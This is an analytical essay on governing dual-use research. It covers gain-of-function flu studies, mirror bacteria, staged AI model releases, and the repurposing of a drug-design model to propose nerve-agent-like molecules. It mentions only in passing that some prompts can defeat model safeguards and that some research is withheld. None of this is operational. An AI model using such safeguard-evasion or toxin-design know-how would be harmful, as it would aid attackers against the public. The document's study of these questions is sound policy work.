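In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar". They covered too many subjects to agree on a single statement. Over the following months they drafted separate appeals, which they called entreaties, and published the 27 that at least a tenth of the participants, or about 30 people, had endorsed.

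One entreaty condemned biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organisers had excluded. Another, on AI in biotechnology, recommended, among other things, building safeguards into new AI tools and improving screening for harmful molecules designed with them, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The AI entreaty also proposed "data access levels", which would sort AI models by risk much as biosafety levels sort experiments. The drafters thought such levels would need other measures too, such as checks on users' credentials. Bromberg, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, acknowledges that developers have yet to create or properly evaluate many possible safeguards, and calls for consistent regulations across countries.

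Cobb reports that the participants in 2025 did not debate the genetic modification of human embryos, which the 1975 conference had also passed over. They gave little attention to gain-of-function research on viruses, even though the organisers had specifically raised it and it had caused some of the bitterest disputes in biology since 1975.

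## Bird flu experiments and mirror bacteria

In 2011 two teams of virologists made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. Ferrets are the best animal stand-in for people in influenza research, so the results suggested that H5N1 could become able to spread between people. Neither team had reported an accident, and the first objections were mainly to two papers describing their methods. Sealed laboratories had helped to calm the dispute over recombinant DNA, but they can't stop others from using a published method.

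### The request to withhold the methods

Ron Fouchier led one team, at the Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. NIH funded both. Ordinary H5N1 seldom infects people, and those who catch it usually get it from birds. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) gives a fatality rate of 52 per cent for the 854 human cases recorded by 2016. The rate in the 1918 influenza pandemic was about 2.5 per cent. According to the paper, a pandemic strain as deadly as natural H5N1 could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people.

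Evans and colleagues note that the airborne strains in the experiments were less deadly than natural H5N1, at least in ferrets. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, had reported in February 2012 that the Dutch strain would keep the virus's usual fatality rate, which it put at 60 per cent. That figure is probably too high even for natural H5N1, since doctors are more likely to record severe cases than mild ones.

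Fouchier's Dutch team described its work at a conference in September 2011 and then submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka's team submitted one to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both. Late that year it asked that the papers omit "methodological and other details" that would let someone with harmful aims repeat the experiments. The researchers reluctantly agreed, and they accepted a 60-day halt to H5N1 research.

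In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to remove a data hazard. The idea hazard was already public, because anyone who had heard about the conference talk knew that the virus could become transmissible between mammals. Withholding the methods might have slowed an imitator, but it would also have denied them to scientists who wanted to check wild viruses for the same changes. The board therefore needed a way to share the full papers only with people who had a good reason to see them. Five years later it wrote that efforts to develop such a system were "to date unsuccessful".

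The government could not simply order the cuts. NSABB only gave advice, and the authors and editors made the final decision. In 2005 the board unanimously approved a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, but the editor-in-chief of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published it "even if the NSABB had voted otherwise".

Secrecy law also gave the government little power to restrict publication, because NIH had funded the studies as open research, which NSDD-189 and the export rules largely leave unrestricted. In 2016 NSABB said the government had no authority to require redactions in a paper it did not own or control.

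In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a small meeting about the studies. It invited only people directly connected with the studies and kept their names confidential. SIPRI objected that the choice was political and that the public had a right to take part. The next month NSABB reversed its recommendation, after the authors revised their papers and said more about the benefits to public health. By the end of June both journals had published the papers, including the methods. The board may have changed its mind on the merits, but it also had no workable alternative, so the reversal is weak evidence that publication was safe.

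Evans and colleagues argue that scientists and journals should not make the final decision in such cases. Judging the risk may require classified information that they cannot see, and both gain from publishing. If a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, hardly anyone would let its discoverers decide whether to publish. The bioethicist David Resnik warns that a power to censor could discourage useful research even if officials never used it. Evans and colleagues share some of this worry, since repressive governments routinely call their critics dangerous. They would therefore allow censorship in extreme cases, but not by an agency that relies only on its own estimate of costs and benefits and is accountable to no one.

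By the time the board saw the manuscripts in 2011, the viruses existed and the main result was public, so better oversight of censorship would not have solved the practical problem.

### Rules for whole classes of experiment

American policy then focused on an earlier stage, when agencies decide what to fund. The 1976 guidelines had applied to a method, recombinant DNA, but whether the new rules on pathogens applied depended on the agent, the expected result or both. This makes sense, because a virus that spreads easily is equally dangerous however researchers made it.

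In 2014 the government paused funding for gain-of-function studies expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful or transmissible. By then critics were as worried about laboratory accidents as about misuse. During the pause, NSABB concluded that some studies should not be done at all because their risks outweighed their benefits.

The framework that replaced the pause was more permissive. The government issued it in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that December and began requiring an extra review before funding such work, according to The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The review applied to research expected to produce a more transmissible or virulent form of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Reviewers could approve the work if they thought the benefits justified the risks.

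The 2024 policy on dual-use research set up two categories of research. The first depended on both the agent and the expected result, and covered experiments that might have certain effects on listed pathogens or toxins. The second covered work on pathogens with pandemic potential and depended mainly on the expected result. COGR, an association of research institutions, told its members that universities had to prepare for more reviews because the policy included work that earlier rules had exempted.

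President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect. It called for a replacement policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until then. Whether the order covered a project depended mainly on the expected result. Its definition, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, included work expected to make any infectious agent or toxin more dangerous "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and made its grant holders search their existing projects for it. It ended support for such projects if they were run by foreign institutions in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

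The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy (Reason, 2025). The government approved one in July 2026, more than ten months late. Its definition lists seven outcomes, including increased harm and transmissibility, resistance to treatment, escape from immunity or vaccines, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct agent. As before, research counts if it is expected to produce one of these outcomes, but it also counts if it does so unexpectedly. The policy applies to any biological agent, and the government describes it as a move from lists to risk.

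At the end of 2026 this policy governs federal funding. A separate regulation still controls who may possess certain listed pathogens, so some restrictions still depend on the agent involved, as older ones did. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the suspended projects as paused until the agency had its own rules for applying the policy. Universities have until January 2027 to set up the committees that the policy requires. The policy does not cover most private work, and the government acknowledges that a complete ban would need legislation. But universities that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year.

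### Whether the new definition is too broad

Some scientists who wanted stricter rules are unhappy with these. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, cites the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long advocated tighter control and thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

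A laboratory might want to make a drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis to study how the disease becomes resistant to a new drug. Resistance is one of the seven outcomes. The work is banned only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to medicines or vaccines against those consequences. A board might well allow the study, but the researchers cannot be sure when they apply, and they could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years for a violation. A cautious university might therefore tell them to choose another subject.

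A short list of pathogens would be clearer, but it would miss dangerous results in organisms that nobody had thought to include. The Australian researchers who accidentally overcame vaccination in 2001 were working on mousepox, which does not infect people. A rule that depends on results can catch such work, but it requires researchers to predict what they will find. Worked examples from the review board would reduce the uncertainty without bringing back a fixed list. The policy already requires the board to report on its recommendations every year.

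### Preparedness against accident and misuse

Supporters of these experiments say a dangerous strain may arise in nature anyway, and that it is better to learn its features before it appears. Health officials could then watch for warning signs in animals, and companies could start developing vaccines. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH funded research on infectious disease, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to occur in nature and that scientists had to stay ahead of it. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the 2026 restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

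Critics deny that the work provides this protection. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said when the 2025 order was signed that such research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson makes a similar case in *The Fauci factor*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now. He writes that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that the one that followed the H5N1 experiments came from a coronavirus. He also complains that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began.

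Fauci's comparison leaves out a step. Let N be the yearly chance of a natural pandemic of the kind under study, r the share of its harm that the research would prevent, and a the yearly chance that the research itself leads to a pandemic, through an accident or misuse. If both pandemics would be equally bad, the research reduces the total expected harm only when

r × N > a.

Fauci claimed in effect that N is larger than a. Even if that is true, the experiments could still be a mistake if they prevent very little of the harm. In a hypothetical case where N is 1 in 100 and the research would prevent 1 per cent of the harm, it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk.

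The argument is therefore largely about r, which nobody has measured. Wain-Hobson's evidence counts against the claim that these experiments can identify the next pandemic. It is weaker evidence that they have no value, because preparing for bird flu may still help if bird flu comes later. But r should include only the benefits that safer research could not provide, and scientists can also study H5N1 by monitoring wild viruses or testing vaccines against existing strains. Those who want to make a more dangerous virus should have to show that it would have an additional benefit, since other people would bear most of the risk.

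Containment can lower only part of a. Better airlocks and training reduce the chance of an escape, but they don't stop someone from using the published method elsewhere. Publication may also raise r, because more scientists can use the result for protection. Unless a system can separate those scientists from potential attackers, publication helps both groups, and reviewers have to weigh the benefit against the risk before the experiment produces results.

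The 2026 policy provides for a review within 30 days when research is necessary to respond to a declared emergency or critical to national security. That may help once an outbreak has begun, but it does little to address the preparedness argument, which concerns research done before an outbreak.

### The decision not to make mirror bacteria

The argument that research helps us prepare for natural threats does not apply to mirror bacteria, because they are not known to occur in nature. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components, while its DNA uses right-handed sugars. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules,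 and nobody has made one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report on the evidence. Several of them had long hoped to create mirror organisms until their analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists thought the capability was "at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances.

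They were concerned that immune systems, which recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, might not respond to reversed molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, but the group thought that one that was robust enough could still spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

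The group asked for a content rule. According to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, a Ukrainian news article, they said that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in biological safeguards, without compelling evidence that the organisms would pose no extraordinary danger. They also said that funders should refuse to support attempts, but that research on individual mirror molecules could continue under supervision. The Asilomar scientists had relied on weakened bacteria to make most of their experiments acceptable, but the 2024 group did not trust such measures when a single failure might be irreversible. Because new evidence could in principle end the restriction, it is a restraint on what Sinsheimer called "inopportune" knowledge.

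In an assessment published in the journal *mSphere* in June 2026, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, long-standing defenders of gain-of-function research, also oppose making mirror organisms. They ask whether an experiment addresses a significant threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks and benefits, and whether researchers can minimise those risks. They think making mirror organisms fails this test, partly because "even the remotest possibility" of an escape matters if the result could be existential.

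That phrase resembles the doomsday argument that Stich rejected in the 1970s, which would forbid almost any research. The case against mirror bacteria is stronger because it rests on a specific way in which existing defences could fail, and because a ban would sacrifice little, since the most promising medical uses need only mirror molecules. Stich's warning that a ban might itself lead to disaster is much weaker here than it was for recombinant DNA.

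In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson replies that gain-of-function experiments fail the same three questions. He has a point about consistency, because the H5N1 teams had not published a risk-benefit analysis before their work caused alarm. But H5N1 is an existing threat, so the first question has at least a plausible answer for those experiments and none for mirror bacteria.

### Objections and later developments

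The main scientific objection is that nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so its behaviour is uncertain. British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might help the bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt the most confident predictions of catastrophe, but a weaker reason to build the organism, because researchers can test many of the underlying claims with mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. Scientists also disagree about whether a ban is appropriate at this stage.

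The proposal has still gained support. Its organisers held meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and in 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that self-replicating mirror cells could have catastrophic effects in some scenarios. The US government's 2026 policy classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies are not allowed to fund it.

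*Mirror Life* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, sets out a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. It argues that governments cannot wait for something to go wrong, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the recommendations, which include early cooperation with China. RAND rejects secrecy because the materials and skills are available in many countries, and because secret work would make rivals suspicious.

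Openness is risky here too, because a public warning that mirror bacteria could evade every defence is an idea hazard. RAND recognises that some governments or groups might want the bacteria as weapons, believing they could control them. But the 2024 group could hardly have persuaded other scientists to give up the goal without explaining the danger. It also gave the warning while any imitator still had years of difficult work ahead, whereas the H5N1 teams had already done the hard part by 2011.

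Scientists also had less to lose by stopping. No team had a finished paper or a working organism, and chemists could keep the parts of the field most likely to produce medicines. These advantages will shrink as research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells advances, because some of it could bring a mirror organism closer even if the researchers don't intend to make one. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which of this research to restrict and which only to monitor. The US policy forbids funding for the creation of a mirror organism but does not specify how many of its components a team may build first.

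## Publishing machine-learning research and models

Machine-learning researchers have traditionally shared most of their papers, code and data freely, and sometimes their trained models. In February 2019, OpenAI departed from this practice by announcing a language model, GPT-2, without releasing the larger versions.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI built GPT-2, a model that could write realistic paragraphs of text, in four sizes. At first, the company released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reports that OpenAI also initially withheld the code and training data. Shevlane and Dafoe explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that the company feared people would use the larger models to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments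 and news stories. It also wanted time to test for bias and let society adjust, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021).

OpenAI released the larger versions of GPT-2 in order of size over nine months, while its staff and outside partners studied them. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the gaps between releases gave it time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters. It said then that it planned to release the largest within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the smaller model could change this. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

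Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the delay. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. Later, defending the immediate publication of his own team's model, he accepted that they were dangerous but said researchers needed access to build defences. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

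Two master's students at Brown University objected to OpenAI's withholding of the largest GPT-2 model by building and publishing their own version, to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. This showed that OpenAI's description of its work gave capable people enough to rebuild the model, so withholding the weights could not protect the public for long. The delay may still have been useful, since many spammers could not have rebuilt the model themselves and gained access only because the students published theirs.

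When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the model's potential for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for such uses and no actual cases. It admitted that it could not know of every threat and that a determined group could replicate a model that had not been released.

This is weak evidence about the policy. OpenAI mainly watched online communities, so it would probably have missed a government or a criminal group working in private. Even if nobody misused GPT-2, the delay may have worked, it may have been unnecessary, or the model may have written too poorly to be worth misusing. OpenAI leaned towards the last explanation, since it expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

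Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the release as practice, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. The Allen Institute also staged the release of Grover, a model that researchers had designed to write fake news for study. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

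### When publication helps attackers

OpenAI called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would find the knowledge anyway and that defenders needed it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had assumed too quickly that AI resembled software.

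They proposed that researchers compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. To estimate the help to attackers, researchers should first ask whether attackers would discover the knowledge or learn it from each other anyway. They should then ask whether attackers could use it, since a paper may contain everything they need or may be useless without a great deal of money and skill. Publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves.

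Defenders may also have the knowledge already, in which case a warning adds little. Otherwise, publication helps them only if more people start working on a solution, an effective solution is possible, and those at risk can readily adopt it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

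Other discoveries are much harder to defend against. In 2003 a researcher explained how someone with an ordinary key to an office building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine, so publishing a way to make such a virus would help attackers immediately and might never help defenders.

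Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably improves security less in AI than in software. GPT-2, for example, can write convincing fake text, and nobody can send readers an update that makes them immune to it. Software that detects such text is a partial defence, and OpenAI found that detectors became more accurate when it trained them on the output of larger models. Access to the larger models therefore helped researchers who built detectors, but OpenAI could have given them that access without releasing the weights to everyone.

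The comparison covers deliberate misuse but leaves out accidents, wider economic effects, and the benefits of openness to science and the economy. Shevlane and Dafoe say it should be only one consideration in deciding whether to publish. They also exclude the argument that another team will soon publish the same result, because every team could use it as an excuse. They want each researcher to ask what rule the whole field should follow. That is the right question for a conference or a funding body, but it is less helpful to a single laboratory, which may put itself at a disadvantage by holding back a result that a rival publishes a month later.

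### Limits on sharing or on inquiry

If publication can do harm, researchers could restrict what they share or avoid the dangerous question. In 2020 the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff argued for restricting what is shared, because machine-learning methods are so general that the same basic research supports many harmless and harmful uses, and a ban on it would stop both. He would consider restricting the research itself only in narrow applied areas, such as some work on fake video, and thought that even this would threaten scientific freedom.

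Hagendorff treated openness as a matter of degree. A team can describe its result roughly, publish an outline of the program, release parts of the code, or release everything with a trained model and a tutorial. The more a team withholds, the more skill others need to copy its work. In 2019, for example, the developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published only an outline of it to avoid harming online poker. A team can also share sensitive material with people it trusts, or keep a model on its own servers and let approved users use it over the internet.

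These limits fail when somebody else has already made the tool available. The developers of DeepNude, which turned photographs of women into fake nudes, withdrew the program soon after its release, but people could still use it on other websites. Limits on sharing also do not stop an organisation from keeping a finding secret and misusing it. Hagendorff recognised this danger in intelligence agencies and wanted public scrutiny of their methods. Some dangerous findings have no equivalent of a software fix, and he made an exception to his position for certain areas, where he thought researchers had a duty not to do the work at all.

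Senent and Bueso (2022), in *The Banality of (Automated) Evil*, make that exception much larger. They define the aim of science as knowledge for the good of humanity and argue that the field should forbid research that works against that aim. Their clearest example is Wang and Kosinski's study of faces and sexual orientation, which they think nobody should have done while many countries still persecute gay people. They also discuss deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. They cite a 2019 report that found 96 per cent of deepfakes were pornographic and all the victims were women. In India, men used one to harass and threaten a journalist who had exposed corruption, and she stayed offline for months.

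The harm in these cases is serious, but "the good of humanity" is a poor test for a rule. Researchers who expect their work to do harm seldom say so, and reviewers would have to predict how other people will use the work. Deepfakes also grew out of general techniques for recognising and generating images, which have many good uses, so a review board in 2010 would have had no obvious line of research to forbid.

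Senent and Bueso's practical proposals are closer to Hagendorff's. They would restrict access to large collections of personal data and to code that people can use without understanding it, for example by offering identified users only a demonstration. They also want universities to put less weight on how many papers a researcher publishes, so that researchers lose less by holding one back. As an example to follow, they point to the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's production of enriched uranium. Because that agreement restricted a material rather than a line of inquiry, it is better support for controlling data than for forbidding questions.

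How well such controls work depends on the attacker. Most people who make abusive deepfakes could not write the software themselves, so restricting access to it would have stopped many of them. But face-swapping code had been on a public website for about five years by the time Senent and Bueso wrote. Restricting ready-made code would also hardly slow a government with its own engineers.

### What conference review can stop

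Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the field has tried to apply its ethical rules there. Ashurst and colleagues separate three concerns that these rules often mix up: research integrity, process harms and downstream consequences. Research integrity concerns whether the findings are honest and reliable. The other two largely correspond to process risk and outcome risk. Process harms include poor treatment of people hired to label data, and danger to other drivers when researchers test a self-driving car on public roads.

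In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader effects of their work. In 2021 it adopted a checklist with questions about possible harm to society. Conferences can also send a paper to ethics reviewers and reject it if the danger seems too great. Ashurst and colleagues found that such measures were not yet common, and that researchers disagreed about how to design them and whether they would work. They suggested asking more of research that is close to practical use or makes something new possible, and warned against expecting researchers to make up for the lack of laws on finished products.

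A conference can enforce rules on integrity and process fairly well. Reviewers can see whether a paper supports its claims, and they can ask whether the subjects agreed to take part. They can do much less about downstream consequences, because the authors may already have posted the paper publicly before it is reviewed. Rejection then denies them the conference's approval but leaves the paper public. A company that does not need academic credit can ignore the conference altogether.

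Conference rules can still influence what people choose to study, because academics need accepted papers for their careers. If a conference announced in advance that it would reject work on predicting criminality from faces, fewer students would spend a year on it. Rejecting such papers without announcing a rule would deter only the people who heard about the rejections.

Rules on integrity can also conflict with rules on misuse. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors report whether they have included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. Hagendorff, Senent and Bueso would sometimes withhold these materials. A team that does so because of the risk of misuse may therefore look less rigorous to reviewers than one that publishes everything, unless the conference accepts a good reason for withholding them.

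### Secrecy with an end date

Computer security has a third option besides full publication and permanent secrecy. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, suggests a remedy if possible, and publishes after the maker has had a limited time to prepare a fix. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay is often only about a month, and he used this to criticise OpenAI for waiting much longer.

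The end date is important because a company that expected a researcher to stay silent forever could leave its customers exposed and save the cost of a repair. A deadline puts pressure on the company to act, and users then learn from the published findings why they should install the update. The researcher withholds information because of what it reveals, as under a content rule, but only while this protects people.

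Coordinated disclosure works better for models that companies host themselves than for models whose weights have been released. If a researcher discovers a prompt that makes a hosted chatbot ignore its safeguards, the developer can change the chatbot on its own servers and protect every user at once. A developer that has released the weights cannot update the copies that people have already downloaded.

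Delaying publication until a flaw can be repaired fits GPT-2 much less well. OpenAI borrowed the delay, but the danger was the model's ability to write, and there was no fix to wait for. Partners could use the time to study the model and build better detectors. OpenAI decided to release GPT-2 because it had seen little misuse and others could copy the model.

### The limited release of Mythos and Astra

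By 2026 AI developers had models that could find and exploit software flaws, and they restricted access to the models themselves. In April Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected users. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but restricted what most people could do with it. OpenAI said it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would have its full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said the company planned to widen access and relax the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

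The reasoning resembles that behind coordinated disclosure. If people who maintain important software can use such a model before criminals can, they can find and repair flaws first. The conditions Shevlane and Dafoe set out are also more favourable here than for GPT-2, because software makers can fix the flaws and send the fixes to users. The advantage is smaller for hospitals and factories that run old systems and rarely update them.

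Deciding when to stop withholding a model is harder. A researcher who reports one flaw can publish once the maker has fixed it, but a model can keep finding new flaws, including some in software that hasn't been written yet. A developer could wait until defenders have repaired most of the flaws the model finds easily, or until rivals offer the public something similar, when withholding its own model would protect nobody. The Brown students made that happen sooner for GPT-2 by releasing their replication. Far fewer groups can afford to train a frontier model, but they include competing companies and governments, and a government might not announce that it had trained one.

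Limited release also lets a company decide who gets the head start. It may favour large customers over the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, even though a flaw in that software could affect more people. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral board should choose who receives early access to a model. The proposal was mainly about independent audits, and the board would also reassure auditors that they would not lose access for publishing unflattering results. Such a board would suit cyber models equally well, because outsiders otherwise have to rely largely on the developer and its chosen partners for evidence that a restriction is justified.

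Restrictions on a hosted model are easier to change than a decision to publish weights. The developer can withdraw access from someone who misuses the model, or tighten its refusals when it discovers a way around them. These restrictions protect the public only while the refusals work and nobody steals the weights. The developer's own staff still have the full model, so the restrictions address misuse by customers but not the risk that a company misuses the model or loses control of it. Export controls on weights are meant to stop some transfers abroad, and they do not determine who should have access domestically.

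### A protocol for withholding alignment research

Safety researchers also have to decide whether to publish their own results. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave acceptably even when someone tries to make them misbehave, often produces methods for defeating safeguards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposed a procedure for deciding when a team may withhold such material, intended to prevent the exception for dangerous information from becoming a cover for "selective opacity".

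Suppose researchers at an AI company claim that a new safeguard makes a model much less likely to help someone build a weapon. To test it, they collected prompts that defeat older safeguards, and they do not want to publish them. Under Navaie's protocol they would first choose one of four levels of disclosure:

- L0: publish the code, the results and any data that the law allows.
- L1: publish the work but remove the dangerous details.
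- L2: give sensitive material only to vetted outsiders, who can repeat or attack the experiment.
- L3: delay release, but announce at once that the material exists and why the team is holding it back.

The team might choose L1 for the paper and L2 for the prompts. A committee would then review the restriction. It must include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer not involved in the study, and an outside expert. A company may replace the outside expert with its internal safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. But because this paper claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure, the committee must still include a named external reviewer. To use the claim to justify releasing a model, the company would need a standing body with recorded minutes, like a university's ethics board.

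The committee must complete and sign a five-part form. The first three parts cover who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether removing details or controlling access would reduce that harm. The last two record the level of disclosure and a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction.

The team then records in a public log the kind of material withheld, the level, the review date and the names of the committee members. Anyone may challenge the restriction as too broad, question the committee's independence, or object if the secrecy continues past the review date. A challenge leads to a second review by a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the first decision.

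The protocol applies a content rule, since the committee judges the material by what someone could do with it. Its best feature is separating the evidence for a claim from the means of doing harm. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects. In the example, readers could learn how often the safeguard failed without seeing the prompts that defeated it.

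### Whether it prevents commercial secrecy

Suppose the prompts also defeat the company's current product, and its managers mainly want to hide this from customers. The committee could still complete the form truthfully, because the prompts are dangerous. The public motive and the commercial one support the same decision, and no form can show which of them persuaded the company. This matters little if the company restricts only the prompts, but much more if it also uses L3 to delay the results.

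Under Navaie's scheme, commercial confidentiality is also a legitimate reason to withhold material, and the same four levels apply to trade secrets and dangerous information. But the committee's form covers only misuse. A company that wants to protect a trade secret therefore has no obvious place to say so, and has a reason to describe the secret as a danger. The log would be more informative if it recorded the two grounds separately and companies had to say when they were relying on the commercial one.

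The rules on independence are weakest for less important claims. The safety reviewer must be independent of the study but not of the company, and the internal safety team can replace the outside expert. For early research, all three parts of the committee could therefore come from one employer. At the higher levels, the external reviewer prevents this, though one outsider may still find it hard to argue with committee members who know the system much better.

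The review date is also less binding than a deadline in computer security. A security researcher normally publishes when the deadline arrives, but the committee only has to consider a wider release on the review date. Someone could challenge a restriction that continued past that date, but would have to do so without seeing the material. If the rule were to release the material by default unless a new committee found a continuing danger, the company would have to make the case for keeping it restricted.

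Even with these gaps, the protocol would make commercial secrecy riskier, because members sign a public record and a false description of the danger could embarrass them later. Navaie would add random checks of published materials and independent tests of some important claims, chosen by lottery. Authors would also have to disclose any access to models or computers that other researchers lack. A company could still mislead everyone, but it would need more people to cooperate, and more of them could be caught.

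Nobody has yet shown that the withholding committee works. Navaie's scoring system for research papers, a separate part of the proposal, was tried on eight papers, and a second person scored only three of them. In another pilot, he examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. That suggests a need for outside scrutiny, although he coded the papers alone and the sample was tiny. Neither pilot tested the committee.

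Adoption may be the larger obstacle. Navaie acknowledges that a company that accepts the extra work alone gives its competitors an advantage. He suggests that conferences could require the process for important safety claims, that funding bodies could spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent results, and that regulators could write the process into their codes. A conference requirement would apply only to researchers who want to publish, so a company willing to forgo publication could avoid the committee, the log and the appeal.

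## Biological AI models and the data they learn from

Conference rules and disclosure protocols apply once researchers have something to publish. AI models for chemistry and biology can be dangerous before then, because a model built to design medicines may also be able to design poisons. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, to speak about this risk.

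Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tried it with their own software, which proposed new medicines and normally avoided toxic molecules. They made it look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, on a 2015 Mac, the program generated 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The molecules included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new compounds that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

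Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They did not use the computer to narrow down the list, and they did not make or test any of the molecules. They and their colleagues published a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and briefed the White House science office. They left out the operational detail, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of AI in cancer drug design. In Bostrom's terms, they published the idea hazard but withheld the data hazard.

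The experiment's danger was entirely an outcome risk. The team did no laboratory work, so it broke no laboratory rule. It ran a familiar program, with no human subjects or dangerous materials, and nobody had to review the experiment for misuse. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the team as saying that machine-learning research did not require scientists to consider misuse and that their own training had not prepared them to.

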